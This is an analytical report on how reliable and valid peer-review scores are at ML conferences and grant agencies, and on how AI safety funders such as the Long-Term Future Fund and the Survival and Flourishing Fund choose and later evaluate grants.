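Leaving out withdrawn papers also makes reviewers seem to agree less, even if nobody has changed how they review. Authors tend to withdraw after poor first reviews, so withdrawn papers are often ones that any committee would reject, and the papers that remain are more alike. By 2025, authors withdrew a quarter of reviewed papers. Leaving these out lowers Arbuzov and colleagues' first-round correlation for that year from about 0.22 to 0.16. In Huang's simulation with two reviewers per committee, the split rate rises by 0.62 percentage points a year among decided papers, but by only 0.21, too small to distinguish from zero, when withdrawn papers are included. Arbuzov and colleagues already count most of the withdrawn papers that had ratings, so withdrawals do not explain the first-round decline.

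Overall, the evidence is fairly good that a first-round ICLR rating now carries less information about a paper than it did in 2023. There is no good evidence that final decisions became less stable through 2025, and nobody has measured what happened to them afterwards. Only some of the main figures come from real second committees:

| Evidence | Result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, 166 papers | Committees split on 25.9% | Measured |
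| NeurIPS 2021, 882 papers | Committees split on 23.0%; a rerun replaces 50.6% of acceptances | Measured |
| ICLR 2025, two reviews of one paper | Correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.33 after replies and discussion | Measured |
| ICLR 2023–2027, two first-round readings | Correlation falls from 0.27 to 0.19 | Estimated from real ratings with a model |
| ICLR 2027, rerun with fresh reviewers | 47% of the accepted list returns | Simulated |
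| ICLR 2025, rating changes without new information | Share of the list that belongs falls from 61.3% to 57.7% | Simulated |
| ICLR 2017–2025, two committees | Split on 20–25% | Simulated |

### What a reliable score would cost

The obvious remedy is to average more reviews. If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging k reviews leaves the variance that comes from the papers unchanged and divides the variance that comes from error by k. The average scores of two separate panels of k reviewers then have a correlation of

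R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where r is the correlation between two single reviewers. This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with extra questions.

For r = 0.19, the predicted reliability of a panel's average rating is 0.57 / 1.38, or about 0.41, with three reviewers. It rises to 0.70 with ten and to 3.8 / 4.61, or about 0.82, with twenty. The first few extra reviewers help most: going from three to ten adds 0.29, while the next ten add only 0.12.

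Arbuzov and colleagues assume three hours per review, so twenty reviews would take 60 hours per paper. Reviewing every paper at ICLR 2027 this way would take about 1,200 working years, compared with the 188 that the first round had taken by early November. Smaller increases would help little. In their simulation, going back to 2026's number of reviews per paper would take about 50 more working years and raise the share of accepted papers that belong on the list from 58.5 to 60.8 per cent.

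An alignment journal handles far fewer papers and could afford more reviews of each. At ODYSSEY's rate of about $300 per review, twenty reviews would cost about $6,000. Finding twenty people who can follow the paper would be harder, since the Alignment Journal has yet to fill most of its reviewer places. Using twenty reviewers also wouldn't remove a bias they all share.

Under the formula, the best-known estimate from 2014 also conflicts with how closely the two committees agreed. Cortes and Lawrence calculated from all the conference's scores that about half the variance in a reviewer's score came from the paper, after correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous. That means r is about 0.5, so the average scores of two committees of three should correlate at 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies an r of only about 0.29. Reviewers on the same committee may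 have influenced one another and so agreed more than outsiders would have. Whatever the reason, agreement within one panel is a poor guide to whether a second panel would agree.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, propose to get many judgements of each paper by making most of them short. Out of 1,000 submissions, their design works as follows:

1. An AI system checks each paper for clear writing and basic errors of reasoning, without judging the idea, and turns back 200. A conference could leave this step out.
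2. The AI system drafts a short summary of each paper, covering the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence, and the authors correct it. One author of each submission also serves as a reader. Readers rank sets of ten summaries from best to worst, which takes about an hour per set, and each paper appears in twenty sets.
3. The 300 highest-ranked papers receive three full reviews each, and the conference accepts 245 of them.

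At two hours per full review, the ranking takes 1,600 hours and the reviews take 1,800, which together is 57 per cent of the 6,000 hours needed to give every paper three full reviews. In a simulation with ICLR 2027's level of noise, the staged process accepts 76 per cent of the best quarter of papers, compared with 57 per cent when every paper gets three full reviews.

Much of that gain follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, since each paper now gets at least twenty judgements. It depends on the untested assumption that an author ranking summaries judges about as well as a reviewer reading the whole paper. The nearest precedent is ALMA, an astronomical observatory where applicants for telescope time rank one another's short proposals in sets of ten. Across more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings varied about as much as panel members' independent scores had.

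A telescope proposal describes work that its authors want to do, so ranking one is closer to judging an alignment agenda than to checking a theorem. Readers of a summary could compare the promise of two agendas but could not see whether a proof holds. A paper whose value lies in a subtle definition might never reach the full reviewers who could appreciate it. Authors whose papers are rejected at the second step would also get no written review, which is a loss in a field with many newcomers.

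Conferences have so far preferred to limit submissions. For 2027, an author with no major publication may submit to ICLR only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this rule and found that it saved about 4 per cent of reviewing hours but did not improve selection. The newest authors led 76 per cent of the papers it blocked.

### Does a score mean the same in every area?

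Averaging more reviews makes a score more repeatable within one pool of reviewers. But different research areas have different pools, so an alignment paper's score may not be comparable to a computer-vision paper's.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, used 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 to compare papers on different topics that had nearly the same average score. The most striking contrast was among papers that scored about 5.0. In the five topics with the highest acceptance rates, 52.6 per cent of these papers were accepted, compared with 6.6 per cent in the five with the lowest.

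The ratio compares the extremes of 55 topics and pools six years with different cutoffs. Xu and colleagues call it a maximum, not a typical effect. For papers that scored about 5.0 in 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics was 6.2 percentage points, and the gap between topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 15.3 points.

Even the typical gap may be largely due to chance. If two topics each had 60 papers at that score and the same underlying acceptance rate of one in three, random variation alone would typically leave their observed rates nearly 6 points apart. A joint test of all the topics gives better evidence. It checks whether a paper's topic helps predict its acceptance once its score and year are known. Topic does help, but the evidence is not overwhelming. In the strictest version of the test, which counts each paper once, a pattern this strong would appear by chance about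 3 per cent of the time.

The finding does not prove that any area gets unfair treatment. Reviewers in one area may be stricter, so that a 5 from them indicates a better paper, and area chairs may know this and adjust. Area chairs may also rely on the written reviews, which contain information the scores leave out. Xu and colleagues checked whether reviewers' stated confidence, the length of their reviews or the spread of their ratings explained the differences, and none did. They recommend that conferences publish acceptance rates by area and score, so that outsiders can at least see the adjustments.

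Xu and colleagues give no separate figure for alignment, so their results don't show whether a 5 indicates better or worse work there than in other areas. If an alignment paper and a vision paper both score 5, a funder should not conclude that reviewers thought them equally good. Comparing each paper with others in its own area is safer. But alignment work is itself varied, and the interpretability paper and the theoretical agenda would probably go to different reviewers.

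No known experiment has had two panels review the same set of alignment papers either. The earlier experiments that Arbuzov and colleagues list cover machine-learning and algorithms conferences, psychology articles and grant applications, and none deals with alignment papers alone. The NeurIPS figures are the best available guide, but alignment reviewers could agree more or less than those figures suggest. They may disagree more about agendas, because their judgments depend so much on which future dangers they think matter. They may also agree more, because the field is small and they learned from the same people.

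The Alignment Journal could test whether a second panel would reach the same verdict by sending some submissions to two sets of reviewers. It would learn more by comparing their scores than by comparing their decisions, since a few dozen papers yield very few acceptances. With 50 papers and a true correlation of about 0.5 between the two panels' scores, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.12. That is precise enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from 0.4, but not 0.6 from 0.5.

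## Do high scores predict which research succeeds?

Two panels could give every alignment paper the same score and still both favour the wrong work. Checking validity requires comparing the scores with what later happened to the research. Cortes and Lawrence did this seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, for all its papers, not only those that two committees had reviewed. They measured success by the logarithm of each paper's citations, which stops a few famous papers from dominating the result.

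For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and citations was 0.05, with a standard error of about the same size. The scores barely predicted which of these papers other researchers would use. The correlation was higher, at 0.22, among the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers for which Cortes and Lawrence found later versions. They concluded that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones.

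A correlation of 0.22 is still low, since it means scores account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the citation measure. Disagreement among reviewers isn't the main reason. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, so by the square-root rule an average score could have correlated at up to 0.74 with some other measure of quality. The committees evidently shared opinions about the papers that had little to do with later citations. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

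Two other items on the review form predicted the accepted papers' citations better than the overall score did. Reviewers' answers about whether a paper could have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which later readers also find easier to use.

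### Why citations are a poor stand-in

Researchers use citations to measure success because they are easy to count and nobody has a better record of how thousands of papers turned out. But papers collect citations for many reasons besides being right. Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues point out in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) that the most cited papers often provide things that help other people make progress, such as datasets, benchmarks, tools and surveys. A paper can also get fewer citations because its equations are difficult or because it settles a question and leaves no follow-up work to do. Authors can also buy citations.

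A paper's early citations can predict its later ones. Among 3,710 computational linguistics papers from 2016, Church and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between citations in 2017 and citations in 2019. Appearing at the field's main conference had a correlation of only 0.07 with 2019 citations, although a yes-or-no measure could never predict such a widely varying count very well. Early citations may predict later ones because good papers stay useful or because researchers cite what they have seen others cite, and the correlation can't show which.

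Citations are an even worse measure of how much a paper reduces risk. A benchmark for honesty could get thousands of citations without making any AI system safer, while a short report showing that a safeguard fails might get ten, yet keep a company from relying on that safeguard. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations don't capture adoption by industry or use in public policy, two of the main ways alignment research could prevent harm. Of the two NeurIPS submissions described earlier, the interpretability paper would probably be cited more than the theoretical agenda because other teams could look for the same pattern in newer models, but that would not show that it reduced risk more.

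### When all the proposals are good

Grant reviewers judge proposed work, so their task is closer to scoring a research agenda. Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. About three reviewers score each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

In 2018 Pier and colleagues copied this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They estimated the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same application at zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed in how they did it, so the same number of weaknesses could lead to a good score from one and a poor score from another. Other writers have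 cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

However, NIH had already funded all 25 applications, some after a revision. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) argue that studying only good applications, a problem statisticians call range restriction, can push the estimate of reviewer agreement to zero even if reviewers agree quite well across all applications.

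Suppose eight proposals receive scores from 1 to 8, where 8 is the best, and a funder supports all of them. In order of score, from lowest to highest, they produce 2, 4, 1, 3, 6, 8, 5 and 7 useful results. The correlation between score and results is 0.76. If the funder had supported only the four proposals with the highest scores, it would have seen only the last four results, and the correlation among those is zero. Those four proposals produced 6.5 results on average and the other four would have produced 2.5, but the funder might decide from the zero correlation that its reviewers were useless.

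Leaving out the weaker proposals also lowers agreement between reviewers. As with the withdrawn ICLR papers, it makes the remaining ones more alike, while reviewers' individual errors stay as large as before.

Erosheva and colleagues examined 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.61. For 72 applications to another biomedical programme, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. Among only the best-scored two thirds of the NIH applications, the estimated reliability of a single reviewer's score fell to zero.

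That last result probably exaggerates the problem, because they used the same ratings to choose the best applications and to measure agreement. This removes more of the spread between applications than an independent selection would. Pier and colleagues instead used applications that earlier NIH reviewers had selected. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, and three separate reviewers pick the top 18 per cent, a single reviewer's reliability among the selected applications should fall from 0.34 to about 0.21. If NIH picked the truly best 18 per cent, reliability should fall to about 0.10. The interval that Pier and colleagues reported includes 0.10 but not 0.21, so the reduced spread in quality explains much of their result but perhaps not all of it.

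*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) analyzed a larger experiment with a somewhat wider range of applications. In it, 412 scientists reviewed 48 applications, with about 26 reviews per application. NIH eventually funded all 48 projects, but half of the applications were earlier versions that it had turned down. The average score from three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2. Reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers, or at least 17 for scores of the research's significance.

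Reviewers agreed most about the investigator. Forscher and colleagues speculate that this is because reviewers can simply count a scientist's past grants and publications, which would make their scores more reliable but not necessarily more valid. Choosing reviewers differently may not raise agreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to test whether agreement depended on factors including reviewers' expertise, experience and similarity to one another, and found mostly small effects.

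### Do better-scored grants produce more?

The large study most favourable to grant reviewing is by Li and Agha (2015), who followed 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH converts reviewers' scores into percentiles, where a lower number is better. Li and Agha compared grants from the same field and year, and adjusted for the investigator's publications, past grants, career stage and institution. A percentile score one standard deviation worse, or about ten points, was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents that built on the research.

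The adjustment for past success matters because reviewers could otherwise appear to predict success just by favouring famous applicants. The scores were most informative about the most highly cited papers. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22 per cent fewer papers in the most cited 0.1 per cent, so reviewers seemed to recognise some exceptional work.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. It kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, scores accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If one grant is picked at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant has the better score about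 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 17 per cent produced no citations at all.

The two results are compatible. Fang and colleagues also found that each percentile point was associated with a difference of about 9.6 citations, so grants ten points apart differed by 96 on average. That is a large difference across thousands of grants, but a funder can learn little from it about any one grant, because the standard deviation in citations across all of Li and Agha's grants was 574. Even in the narrower group, grants with scores of 2 or better collected significantly more citations than the rest, which is consistent with Li and Agha's finding about the top scores. But between 3 and 20, where most funding decisions now fall, Fang and colleagues found that scores could not accurately predict a grant's productivity.

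Rising citation counts might account for some of the remaining relationship. Papers' average citations roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while NIH became stricter, so newer grants could have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha dealt with this by comparing grants within the same year, but Fang and colleagues could not adjust for it. NIH also often cut the budgets of grants it funded despite poor scores, which could have reduced their output.

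Fang and colleagues' sample has an even more restricted range than Li and Agha's. It is the right sample for a funder that has already turned away the weaker applications and must choose among the rest, but it would be seriously flawed for testing whether reviewers have any judgement at all.

Range restriction probably doesn't fully explain the weak correlation among accepted papers in the NeurIPS follow-up either. If scores followed a bell curve and had the same straight-line relationship with citations across all submissions, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence found 0.05, about two standard errors lower. The comparison is rough because they failed to trace nearly half of the rejected papers.

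### Drawing lots

If reviewers can barely distinguish between good proposals, a funder could stop asking them to rank those proposals. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best fifth of applications. NIH would then choose among these at random or according to its own priorities. The Health Research Council of New Zealand already uses a lottery in one of its schemes, after reviewers have removed unsuitable proposals.

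Funding decisions already depend partly on chance. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an Australian analysis that repeatedly redrew the reviewers for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59 per cent lost it in some of the redraws, and only 9 per cent of all applications won every time. An open lottery would at least make the role of chance explicit, and once applications had passed the initial check, reviewers could not favour their friends or penalise unusual ideas.

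During the American stimulus programme that began in 2009, one NIH institute funded 165 grants that missed its usual funding cutoff and 458 that met it. Wang reports that the two groups had statistically indistinguishable citation impact per million dollars, though a comparison of this size could have missed a modest difference.

The main argument against a lottery is that even weakly predictive scores improve a funder's choices. A gain of a few percentage points per choice adds up over thousands of choices, and a lottery would lose it. If Li and Agha are right that scores are most useful for identifying exceptional work, the greatest loss would be in finding that work. A funder could instead pay for more reviews of the proposals near the cutoff, or limit the lottery to proposals whose scores are too close to separate.

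A lottery may also save less than it seems to. *Reforming research funding* (Bornmann and Schweiger, 2025) cites an estimate that applicants bear about 85 per cent of the cost of a grant competition, mostly by preparing proposals, while decision-making takes about 10 per cent. Unless a lottery lets people submit shorter proposals, most of that cost remains. A lottery might also attract more mediocre applications, because they would only have to clear the bar to enter the draw.

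Wang cites surveys in which scientists generally rejected choosing proposals purely at random but accepted random selection once reviewers had screened them.

### One reviewer's golden ticket

A funder might instead use "golden tickets", which let one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers golden tickets in one programme since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Supporters argue that averaging scores favours proposals nobody objects to, and that a single enthusiastic reviewer may have seen something the others missed.

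Wang tested the reasoning behind this on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020, when the conference used a different scale. Suppose one rejected paper has scores of 8, 3 and 3 (an average of 4.7), and another has 5, 5 and 5 (an average of 5). A golden ticket might get the first accepted, but a conference that accepted more papers in order of average score would take the second.

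To imitate golden tickets, Wang ranked the papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after removing the part predicted by average score and number of reviewers. Wang then compared several ways of choosing extra papers, adding 10 per cent to the number ICLR had accepted each year. The outcome measure was each paper's citation percentile, after two years, among submissions from the same year.

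| How the extra papers are chosen | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Amount of disagreement | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Source: Wang.

Choosing by average score beat the imitation golden tickets by 7.75 percentile points. Wang also compared pairs of papers with the same average score, year and number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had any score above that year's estimated acceptance threshold. Among 698 pairs with known citations, the difference was only 0.17 points. A lone high score seemed to add no useful information beyond the average.

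The gap of 7.75 points probably makes golden tickets look worse than they would be in practice. The imitation removes whatever the average score could have predicted, but a real reviewer could choose a proposal that others also liked moderately well. Choosing by the highest single score does not remove that information, and it did nearly as well as choosing by the average. Reviewers with only one ticket might also save it for a case where they knew something important, which Wang could not observe. Some of the ICLR scores may date from after discussion, when an enthusiastic reviewer might already have lowered their score.

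The comparison also depends on making some assumption about the roughly 30 per cent of rejected papers that had no traceable citation record. The order of the two main methods stayed the same under all three assumptions Wang tried, but without any assumption the possible range was too wide to settle which came first. The study covers conference papers, most of them finished work, rather than grant proposals. Supporters of golden tickets hope to find rare breakthroughs, and a method could find more of those while doing badly on average citations.

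For now, the study is a reason to compare golden tickets with funding the runners-up before adopting golden tickets. It is also evidence against a lottery among all rejected work, since the average score predicted citations even for work far below the acceptance line. It provides less evidence about a lottery among proposals with nearly equal scores.

### Screening and ranking alignment work

Reviewers seem to agree more readily that a proposal is poor than that it is excellent. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether poorer applications deserved funding 81 to 82 per cent of the time, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the time for the top ones. Chance explains some of that difference, because reviewers who score most applications below the funding line will often both reject the same one. But the pairs' scores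 were further apart on the poorer applications, because an application can fall below the line in many ways.

In Li and Agha's study, reviewers' scores predicted which grants would produce exceptional papers but did not help identify those that would produce little-cited ones. This also complicates the idea that reviewers only recognise bad work. However, the study covered only funded grants, and NIH had already rejected most of the weak applications.

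It is therefore reasonable to have reviewers screen out alignment work with clear faults, such as an experiment without a necessary comparison or a theorem that does not follow from its assumptions. Those are faults however advanced AI turns out. Screening agendas is riskier, because reviewers may underrate an agenda from an unfamiliar school whose assumptions they don't share. None of these studies followed alignment work separately, so nobody knows how often this happens.

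Ranking the good proposals is much less certain. If one agenda averages 7.5 and another 7.0 from three reviewers each, the difference is a poor reason to fund only the first. A funder would do better to consider whether the two agendas would fail for different reasons, what each would cost, and whether it could afford a small first stage of both.

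## What do funders of AI safety know about their own judgement?

Funders of AI safety research regularly have to choose between good proposals. Some send proposals to reviewers and a board, while others let each evaluator direct a share of the money. Funders publish a fair amount about how they decide, but information about how their choices turned out is harder to find.

### The Alignment Project

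The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. In early 2026, AISI announced the results of the first round in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5 per cent of all applications.

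Most of the selection happened at the first stage. Applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, another 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) lists five criteria:

- relevance to the project's research priorities
- feasibility within the proposed time and budget
- innovation that goes beyond incremental improvements
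- actionability, meaning tangible outputs and a plan for getting people to use them
- a team and budget likely to deliver the work.

The published timetable allowed one week for this stage, at which AISI turned down nearly nine in ten applicants.

Shortlisted applicants then worked with a research sponsor to improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The guidance required the final panel to be independent of the sponsors, so that nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write. Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria. The guidance contains no rule for combining these opinions.

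The five criteria also omit a project's probability of success and how much it would reduce risk. A proposal could win because reviewers were confident in a modest idea or because they thought an idea that would probably fail was still worth trying. Unless they recorded their reason, nobody could later tell whether funding a failed project had been a mistake.

When a project ends, the Alignment Project team reviews a final report to check that the grantee delivered the agreed outcomes. This review should catch a grantee that did not do the work, but it won't show whether the money would have achieved more if spent on one of the roughly 740 projects that AISI turned down.

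### Votes and discussion at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund is a charitable fund that makes many grants to individuals, including people new to alignment research. It used a less formal process to choose the 21 grants, worth $875,150, in its *April 2019* (2019). The fund's managers used a "mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion", and the manager most excited about each grant usually wrote the public explanation.

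Some of the explanations are unusually frank. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, to work on limiting the side effects of an AI system's actions. Habryka admired how Turner had approached the field but doubted that this line of research would solve the main problems. He would probably not have recommended the grant without endorsements from other researchers.

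It is hard to say what result would have proved Habryka right. If Turner's research had failed but Turner had become an excellent alignment researcher, the grant would have succeeded by one standard and failed by another. For three other research grants of $30,000 each, the Long-Term Future Fund planned to have researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assess the quality of the work. This outside assessment could have been a useful check, although MIRI itself received $50,000 in the same round.

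### How the S-process works

Jaan Tallinn, an investor and philanthropist, gives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund using a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". The evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, don't have to agree on a list of grants. The process works like this:

1. An applicant asks for a speculation grant, which is money the fund can pay quickly. Approval guarantees that the recommenders will consider the full application.
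2. For each project they want to fund, recommenders draw a curve showing how much good a further dollar would do and how this declines as the project gets more money.
3. Recommenders vote on which projects to discuss, and can revise their curves until the end of the last meeting.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them direct a further dollar.
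5. Software lets the recommenders take turns. At each turn, a small sum goes to the project where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good, given what the project has already received.
6. The funder can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose a funder has $200,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. One project would develop the theoretical agenda described earlier, and the other would extend the interpretability work. To keep the arithmetic short, let the money move in steps of $50,000. Ana and Ben value a dollar in each step as follows:

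| Step | Agenda, Ana | Agenda, Ben | Interpretability, Ana | Interpretability, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Second $50,000 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Third $50,000 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

If the funder trusts them equally, each directs $100,000. Ana gives her first $50,000 to the agenda, and Ben gives his to interpretability. On the next turn, Ana values the agenda's second step at 6 and interpretability's second step at 4, so she gives the agenda another $50,000. Ben chooses interpretability again. Each project ends up with $100,000, even though Ben thinks little of the agenda.

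Averaging their values would give a different result. The agenda's three steps would be worth 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5, and interpretability's would be worth 6, 5 and 4. The four best steps would be worth 6, 5.5, 5 and 4, so interpretability would get $150,000 and the agenda $50,000.

The split also depends on how much the funder trusts each recommender. If Ben directs $150,000 and Ana $50,000, interpretability again gets $150,000. But if Ana directs $150,000, each project still gets $100,000, because Ana would rather fund interpretability's second step than the agenda's third.

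The software compares each recommender's numbers only with that person's other numbers, so doubling all of Ben's values would change nothing. This avoids a common problem with conference scores, where a generous reviewer's 7 may mean the same as a harsh reviewer's 5.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the S-process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. This resembles a golden ticket, and the test on rejected ICLR papers gave little support to relying on one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. But recommenders have a whole budget to spend, and can also use it on projects that others like.

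The Survival and Flourishing Fund directs some of its money through a "synthetic mean recommender", which averages all the recommenders' curves. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows how much difference this can make. In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million in grants through a main track of six recommenders and two specialised tracks, Freedom and Fairness, of three each. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, was due to receive $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the synthetic mean and no more than $170,000 from any one track. MIRI's $1,607,000 came almost entirely from the Freedom track, with $46,000 from the main track.

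The gap between the MIRI figures may not mean that the recommenders sharply disagreed. Once one track has covered most of what a project needs, a further dollar does less good, so recommenders in another track may spend their money elsewhere even if they admire the project. Judging how far they disagreed would require the original curves, not just the final amounts.

Tallinn's trust in the recommenders mattered as much as their opinions of the projects. The three Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six on the main track and over three times the upper end of the fund's estimate for the Freedom track. If Tallinn misjudges a recommender, the software will allocate grants based on that mistake. Nobody can check a curve against what happens later, because it expresses a value rather than a prediction.

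### Complaints from a recommender

In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender from that year's round argues that the curves often failed to represent people's views. One experienced recommender's initial curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them after the author objected. A recommender who may have been the same person commented that the figures made more sense in context but agreed with the criticisms overall.

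The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders also had little time. Organisers told them to expect about 30 hours of work, including an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and rate their interest in each, which is 18 seconds per application if there are 200. The fund planned for six recommenders to direct $10 million to $20 million in the main track. At 30 hours each, that is roughly $56,000 to $111,000 per hour of work, though the author says the required tasks took much longer than 30 hours.

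A staff member replied that recommenders had divided up the applications for closer investigation and had to form opinions on only 50. The fund also planned to interview recommenders after the round about improvements.

*SFF is very suboptimal* complains that nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next, which is its most serious criticism for anyone who wants to know whether recommenders choose well. Most recommenders were also new to the job. The author guessed that the fund's grants achieve over half the value a better system could get from the same budget, but this is an impression that doesn't rest on any measure of what past grants achieved.

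### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, launched Lightcone Commons, a version of the S-process for many funders at once. Funders can choose projects themselves or rely on evaluators, and can see where their money would go before committing any. Funders who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to their total giving in the round. If one funder wants to give a project $100,000 and another with an equal budget wants to give it $150,000, each pays half of the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

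Evaluators can stick to subjects they know and don't have to attend meetings or look at every application. The organisers plan a round every three months and want evaluators to stay on between rounds, which would give the evaluators more chances to see how earlier grants are going.

They also promise funders access to records of the evaluators' debates, to help them judge how good the recommendations are. These records could be valuable if evaluators make specific predictions in them. If an evaluator only writes that a team seems excellent, a funder won't learn much by rereading the note two years later.

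Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them, so an evaluator who handles $2 million earns $40,000 whether or not the projects succeed. An evaluator with a poor record might eventually lose business, but research takes years and the payment depends on persuading funders now. The platform says it recruits evaluators with strong reputations, but the workshops with 123 specialists showed that reputation is a poor guide to accuracy.

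By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants and published a report on what it funded. The grants are only weeks old. The results show which projects appealed to the evaluators and funders, but it will take a year or more to learn much about whether they chose well.

### What happened to 23 grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere tried to find out what the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019 had achieved after at least two years. Working mostly alone, Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, and put each grant into one of five categories.

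| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Source: Sempere.

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected, but six others had too little information to judge. The true figure could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if all six failed, to 74 per cent, if all six succeeded. By money the range is wider, from 41 to 76 per cent, because those six grants were larger than average. Some of the six could well be successes, since when Sempere followed up some grants with no visible results, a few turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

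The categories also don't show how much judgement went into them. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and their average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected but could not tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. Sempere rated a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow as meeting expectations, largely because of what its organiser reported. Sempere had inferred those expectations from the fund's published reasons for the grants, which were sometimes unclear.

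Sempere was disappointed by the success rate at first, then thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Both interpretations are possible because the table counts grants without measuring how much each one achieved. A fund whose grants failed nine times out of ten could still have chosen well if a single grant produced most of the total value.

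The larger problem is that Sempere did not follow the rejected applicants, and the success rate of funded projects alone can't show whether a fund chose well. Suppose a fund supports 20 of 60 applicants and 13 of the 20 succeed, a rate of 65 per cent. The fund chose well if only 10 of the other 40 would have succeeded with the same money, but it did no better than a lottery if 26 would have.

Sempere also had personal connections to some grantees and left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. That was sensible, but it excluded nearly a fifth of the money in the two rounds. Because there was only one assessor, readers also can't tell whether somebody else would agree with the verdicts. The review was a first look that took little effort, and Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done one.

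Funders have since published other information, though much of it covers their decisions rather than the results. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023 and accepted 37.4 per cent of applications. Individuals who choose which projects to fund on the platform Manifund post their reasons there and sometimes revisit them. Joel Becker, who gave $150,000 to the research group Lyptus, wrote that an earlier comment on one of its members "continues to stand up well today". Becker was assessing their own judgement, though, and said that colleagues had heavily influenced the latest assessment. In a 2022 exercise, people also estimated the value of grants by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

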